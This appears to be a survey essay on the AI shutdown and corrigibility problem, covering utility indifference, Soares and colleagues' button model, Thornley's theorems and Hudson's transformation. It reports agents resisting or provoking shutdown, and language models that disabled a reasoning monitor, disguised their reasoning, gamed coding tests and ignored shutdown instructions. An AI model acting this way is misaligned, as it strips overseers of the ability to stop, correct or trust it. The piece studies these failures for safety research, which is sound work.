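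*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that such answers describe the wrong world, because once we have read an answer, we know that the assumption behind it is false. Investors who read a forecast of 6 should expect 7.8. The objection is strong when people want to know what will happen, but weaker when they ask for warnings, because a useful warning describes what will go wrong if nobody acts on it. The alternative is to ask for an answer that will still be true after people have read it, but there may be several. Suppose a prediction that a bank will fail would cause its customers to withdraw their money, and a prediction that it will survive would reassure them. Either prediction would come true if the oracle made it, so the oracle would decide what happens to the bank by choosing between them.

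## Where the imitation breaks down

An agent whose designer doubles its utilities in worlds where X happens will act as if the odds of X had doubled, but only if it can't influence X. Armstrong and O'Rourke define an event as one the agent can't influence if, after any history, the event has the same probability whatever policy the agent follows. Many events that designers care about don't meet this condition, including whether people switch the agent off.

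### Why the zero of utility starts to matter

Action A from the previous section yields 10 units of utility if X happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has chosen A and can now raise the probability of X from 0.2 to 0.3. With utilities doubled in X-worlds, this increase is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 units. If the designer adds 100 to every utility before doubling, the utilities become 220 with X and 100 without it, and the same increase is worth 12 units. If the designer subtracts 100 instead, they become −180 and −100, and the agent will give up as much as 8 units to prevent the increase.

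Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change what an ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern agent chooses, but here it determines whether the agent tries to bring X about or prevent it.

One solution in *Utility vs Probability* is to add a constant to the agent's utility in worlds where X happens, so that its expected utility is the same whether or not X happens. Finding this constant requires the agent's own probabilities, because the expected utility of X is an average over everything that might follow it. If X leads to a result worth 10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to a result worth 0, X has an expected utility of 9, but this falls to 5 if the probability is 0.5. A designer who uses the wrong constant gives the agent a reason to interfere with X.

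The balance can also fail when the agent learns something before X happens. In Armstrong's example, X is a coin landing heads, and someone the AI dislikes bets on the coin. Suppose the AI loses 10 units if this person wins. Until the person picks a side, the AI expects to lose 5 units whichever way the coin lands. Once the person bets on heads, the AI will lose 10 units if the coin lands heads and nothing if tails, so it has a reason to tamper with the coin. Preventing this requires a separate correction for every history that could come before X, which is why Armstrong's 2010 method grouped worlds by their history.

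### Rewarding an agent for shutting down

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines the problem with a simple model of a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, observes whether the programmers press the button, and then takes a second action, which may be to shut down.

The programmers have a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function that meets five requirements:

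1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. The table shows what can go wrong when the agent can either leave the button alone or give up 1 unit of normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

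| First action | Chance of a press | Utility if nobody presses | Score if shutdown is worth 5 | Score if shutdown is worth 9 | Score if shutdown is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Prevent a press | 10% | 9 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Cause a press | 90% | 9 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 14.4 |

With a reward of 5, the agent does best by preventing a press, and with a reward of 15 it does best by causing one. Soares and colleagues' first two theorems generalize this. For any costly action that makes a press less likely, the agent prefers the action to leaving the button alone if the reward is below some level. If the action instead makes a press more likely, the agent prefers it when the reward is above some level. In this example, the levels are 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering cost only 0.1 units, they would be 9.775 and 10.025, so the designer would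 have to set the reward more precisely.

The second fault may be more dangerous, because an agent that wants its programmers to press a button it can't reach could do something harmful to persuade them.

A reward of exactly 10 would work in the table, because the agent can get at most 10 by continuing. But a fixed reward soon becomes wrong as the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery and expects 100 from normal operation, it has a strong reason to avoid shutdown, and if its plans go badly, it has a reason to seek shutdown.

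### Compensating the agent for a press

Soares and colleagues therefore tried a version of utility indifference, in which the reward changes with the agent's prospects. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent gets U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not anyone presses the button. In the table, leaving the button alone now scores 10 and both kinds of interference score 9. The correction doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so after a press the agent still maximises U_S by shutting down.

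However, this agent won't give up any normal utility to keep itself or its machines easy to shut down. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. Adding a mechanism that stops the machines on command lowers normal utility by 0.01. If the machines don't stop after a press, U_S falls by 1,000, but the correction rises by 1,000 to compensate. The agent therefore scores 10 without the mechanism and 9.99 with it, so it leaves the mechanism out, which violates the fourth requirement.

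In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) found a similar weakness in small games between a person and an AI that is learning what the person wants. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign in the AI's reward function, and in half of those the AI does something that loses the person 50 units. A shutdown button would prevent the loss, but the AI can choose a route that bypasses it. A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing. When Carey instead gave the AI a reward equal to whatever it would have expected after reaching the button, its choice depended on trivial differences. The AI went past the button, where people could stop it, if the bypass was slightly worse for it, but took the bypass if it gained something by doing so, perhaps because it could reuse the button's parts.

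### Making improbable things seem certain

The corrected agent also behaves as if nobody will press the button. If it couldn't influence the press, this would be ordinary effective disbelief. But if it can decide which circumstances lead to a press, it can also decide which worlds it ignores.

In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so only watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm scores 10. The agent therefore builds it, even though the arm doesn't make tails any less likely.

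Benja Fallenstein, one of the paper's co-authors, pointed out in 2014 that such an agent can treat almost any stroke of luck as certain. It could buy a lottery ticket and build a device that presses the button unless it wins, much as the AI in the previous section arranged to be blown up if it lost. An agent that can't reach its button could get the same result by committing to do something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people shut it down.

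Armstrong's original method avoids this by comparing only worlds with the same history up to a random event that the agent can't influence. Here, the event is whether the button's signal gets through, which it almost always does.

But the agent still plans as if the signal will fail. Fallenstein imagined the agent offering a businessperson a bet. The agent would make sure someone presses the button, then hand over everything it owns if the signal gets through, or receive ten times as much if the signal fails. The businessperson thinks the signal has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of failing and gladly accepts, and the agent loses everything.

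The worlds where the signal fails are also strange to plan for. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* points out that people in them will be trying again to change or stop the AI, and panicking because something almost impossible has happened. Designers would prefer an AI that is indifferent to whether people choose to change it.

We could perhaps achieve this by having the agent ask what would happen if something blocked the press and left everything else alone, instead of what is likely given that nobody pressed the button. Blocking the arm doesn't turn tails into heads, so building the arm is worth only 5. Soares and colleagues suggested reasoning of this kind but didn't work it out. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* argues that causal versions also allow impossible luck. A commenter on *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* replied that the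 earlier examples had used conditional probabilities, and that the causal version doesn't have the problem. The commenter is right about the coin and the lottery ticket.

But causal reasoning doesn't prevent bad bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that no agent can be robustly indifferent to shutdown and also bet sensibly whenever its options leave the chance of shutdown unchanged. Suppose an indifferent agent is offered a bet that loses 5 units if it shuts down and gains 1 if it doesn't. After taking the bet, an ordinary agent would want to avoid shutdown. To keep this agent indifferent, the correction has to replace the loss of 5 with a gain of 1, so that the agent counts a gain of 1 either way. It will therefore accept the bet however likely shutdown is.

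### Repairing the wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert-venue robot has the same difficulty with a less dramatic event. Its reward at the bar depends on who has a wristband, and it also hands out the wristbands.

If it gives everyone a wristband, a human catches a mistake in only 1/200 of cases, so it averages 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100 of a point. If it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, half the people get one and penalties lower its average by 1/300 of a point, to 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300.

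One repair, the policy counterfactual, replaces "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID". Only adults meet this description, and the robot can't change who is an adult. Serving someone who looks like an adult then earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point on average, and serving someone who looks under age loses 1/3 of a point. Checking every ID would be a poor policy because each check loses the robot a point, but it works well as a standard for calculating rewards.

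The drawback is that people can no longer direct the robot by giving out or removing actual wristbands. An agent with a shutdown button would respond to whether people would have pressed it if the agent had followed some default policy. If the agent was confident that they wouldn't have, it could ignore an actual press.

The causal counterfactual keeps more human control. It uses two events that the robot can't influence, in which the human checks someone's ID and finds either an adult or a minor. Serving a drink gains a point in the first case, loses one in the second and earns nothing if there was no check. Since the human checks only 1% of people, serving someone who looks like an adult is worth about 1/300 of a point, which is enough to make the robot serve them and refuse people who look under age. More generally, once it is certain whether the original event has happened, the robot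 follows the reward meant for that case. Designers have to find suitable events for each application, and these may be rare.

A third repair uses a corrective reward. The robot is rewarded only for accuracy at the door, then for sales at the bar. At the switch, it receives a correction equal to what it would have expected from continuing with its old reward, minus what it now expects from the new one. A wristband that will earn a point at the bar lowers the correction by a point, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. After the switch, it serves anyone who has a wristband.

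Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this is unstable, because the robot would lose nothing by deleting the correction. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of future sales, which gives the robot a small reason to keep the correction. If the correction leaves out a fraction ε of that value, giving a wristband to someone who looks under age gains the robot about 0.99ε of a point and loses it 1/300 of a point in extra penalties. The robot behaves as intended if ε is below 1/297. Designers of a more complicated system would have to find this limit without knowing all the ways the system could profit.

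### Planning for freak worlds

Another problem with effective disbelief is that strong evidence for the ignored event makes the agent plan around unlikely explanations of that evidence. Suppose an agent gets the same utility in every world where X happens, and a reliable instrument reports X. The agent thinks there is one chance in a million that the instrument is faulty and one in a billion that someone faked the reading. Its actions can now change its utility only in worlds where the reading is wrong, so it gives 99.9% of the weight in its plans to the possibility of a fault, even though it knows that X has almost certainly happened.

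The agent that can't believe in President Kennedy's assassination goes through several such stages, first acting as if there had been a conspiracy and eventually as if there had been an undetectable miracle. In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong calls the miracle a "scrambling point", where different pasts lead to the same future. Once the agent accepts the miracle, designers can no longer use the false belief to control it.

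An oracle that ignores worlds where people read its answer needs the opposite arrangement, with one past leading to different futures. Armstrong tries to build a scrambling point into the equipment by using a noisy wire that might erase the answer. This condition is demanding because the oracle must find the erasure uninformative about every realistic past, whereas the Kennedy agent needs only one explanation that makes its future look normal.

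Critics objected that the oracle might still see people responding to its answer. It would then act as if the channel had erased the message but people had read it some other way. In those worlds its answers do influence people, so it would have a reason to manipulate them. Armstrong replied that the oracle would give such a leak very little weight when writing its answer. If the chance of a leak is one in a million, it will plan almost entirely for ordinary erasures. It would give most weight to a leak only after seeing a response, and people can switch it off or reset it before then.

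This is a good reply for a system that answers one question and stops, but an agent that keeps working will eventually have to act on the evidence. Another critic suggested that the Kennedy agent might then look for ways to change the past. An undetectable conspiracy is so unlikely that worlds with strange physics, in which the agent could still prevent the assassination, might dominate its plans.

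Another critic asked whether utility indifference differs from a false belief, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't distinguish a high probability from a high magnitude of value. An agent with a false belief concludes that its senses are faulty, while an indifferent agent acts on the tiny chance that they are. Armstrong replied that utility indifference doesn't work that way. He is right about his 2010 method, which restores the agent's original preferences afterwards, but the critic is right about effective disbelief.

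### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Elliott Thornley, who criticised the claim that coherence theorems exist, published a more general account of the shutdown problem in 2024. He assumed only that agents' preferences meet certain conditions, not that agents maximise a particular combination of utilities.

His first theorem concerns an agent that can make a press of the button more or less likely. Its preferences are transitive, it predicts its own later choices, it prefers better chances of better results, and it doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what will happen after one.

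The second theorem shows why a useful agent will usually prefer one or the other. For example, an agent might have a short life or a long one and discover from zero to five facts in it. It prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, transitivity requires it to prefer a long life with three facts to a short life with three. If the agent can compare all 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, it can be indifferent in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

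Thornley's third theorem adds the agent's patience as a factor. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it shuts down tomorrow or lives through tomorrow without discovering anything. It will then give up all 50 of today's facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown.

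The theorems rule out a simple solution when their conditions hold, but designers could try to change any of those conditions. An indifference correction violates one of them by making the agent's preferences depend on which options it has. Thornley has explored agents with incomplete preferences, which compare two lives only if they are equally long. Such an agent doesn't prefer a longer life to a shorter one, so it has no reason to give anything up for extra time.

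### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes letting the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty. If the agent accepts, it is rewarded as if it had refused and gets a small bonus.

Suppose an agent is heading for a target worth 10 units. On the way, it must cross a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. It can give up 1 unit to make a detour and disable the requests. The table uses a bonus of 0.1.

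| Action | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse any that remain | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept any that remain | 9 | 9.1 |

The detour is a waste because the agent can refuse without penalty. It gets the score for refusing whether it refuses or accepts, so the bonus is enough to make it accept. It receives its reward when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect, and doesn't care about later rewards, so it gains nothing by surviving. Hudson proves that the agent takes the same actions as the original agent until someone requests a change, apart from its willingness to accept.

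Hudson's agent also imitates a false belief, since it chooses as if nothing will ever interrupt it. But it imagines refusing a request, which doesn't change how a coin landed. Building the arm that presses the button on tails would still be worth only 5, so the agent avoids that fault. It would still bet badly on its own shutdown, because it would value the bet as if it were going to refuse the request, then accept the request and lose the bet.

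Hudson extends the method to agents that build other agents by penalising actions that create agents without the same property. This assumes that designers can list those actions, which could be difficult for an agent that writes a lot of software.

In a simple grid-based game, the method produced the intended behaviour most of the time, while the standard alternatives almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected this plan. When told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When told to pursue the transformed goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and their attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. This made them easier to stop, but they still exploited the tests in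 92.2% of cases. Hudson only described the goal in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would make a model adopt it reliably.

### Ranking shutdown above everything else

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give up the continuity axiom instead. They first assume that the value of obeying a shutdown instruction adds to the value of the agent's task, and recover Thornley's difficulty. They then make shutting down better than staying on if the person has said "shut down", and worse if the person has said "don't shut down". Finally, they rank obedience above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for ignoring the instruction.

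This prevents an agent from trading obedience for a sufficiently large reward. But as with other ranked utilities, the lower goal matters only when the options tie exactly on the higher one, so an agent that can always make its obedience slightly more certain may never work on its task. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use valuable resources to check it repeatedly. The ranking also has to cover attempts to influence the instruction. Otherwise, an agent that isn't sure it can obey a shutdown command might do best by making sure nobody gives one.

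### Do the theorems describe realistic agents?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Thornley's theorems don't establish that it is hard to design useful agents that people can stop before they cause an existential catastrophe. The first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, so an agent that cares about avoiding disaster, or about what people want, may then prefer to shut down. The theorems show that designing such agents is hard only if we also assume that the agent will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them.

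Thornley's conditions leave this gap, but Carey's games show how the extra assumption could be true. An AI with a reversed sign in its reward function learns from a request what people want, but still has no reason to comply. A shutdown button is most useful when something of this kind has gone wrong. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes does what we don't want is far from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. How often training produces agents of the second kind is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theorems.

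Thorstad also finds the existing experiments inconclusive. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 language models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, kept working between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied when the instructions explained how to shut down. Nothing harmful depended on the models' compliance, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if something harmful did.

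Thorstad also complains that some remedies make agents less useful. Following Thornley's proposal, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents that are neutral about how long they operate. In one of their games, an agent can press a button that gives it more time to collect coins. A neutral agent chooses at random whether to press it. If the agent can collect one coin without the extra time and 1,000 with it, it averages about 500, while an ordinary agent gets 1,000.

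The loss is real, but some of it comes from what the designers wanted, since an agent that always takes extra time when that time is useful has a reason to resist shutdown. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist. Hudson's transformation avoids the loss in this example, because the agent would take the extra time and still accept a request to stop.
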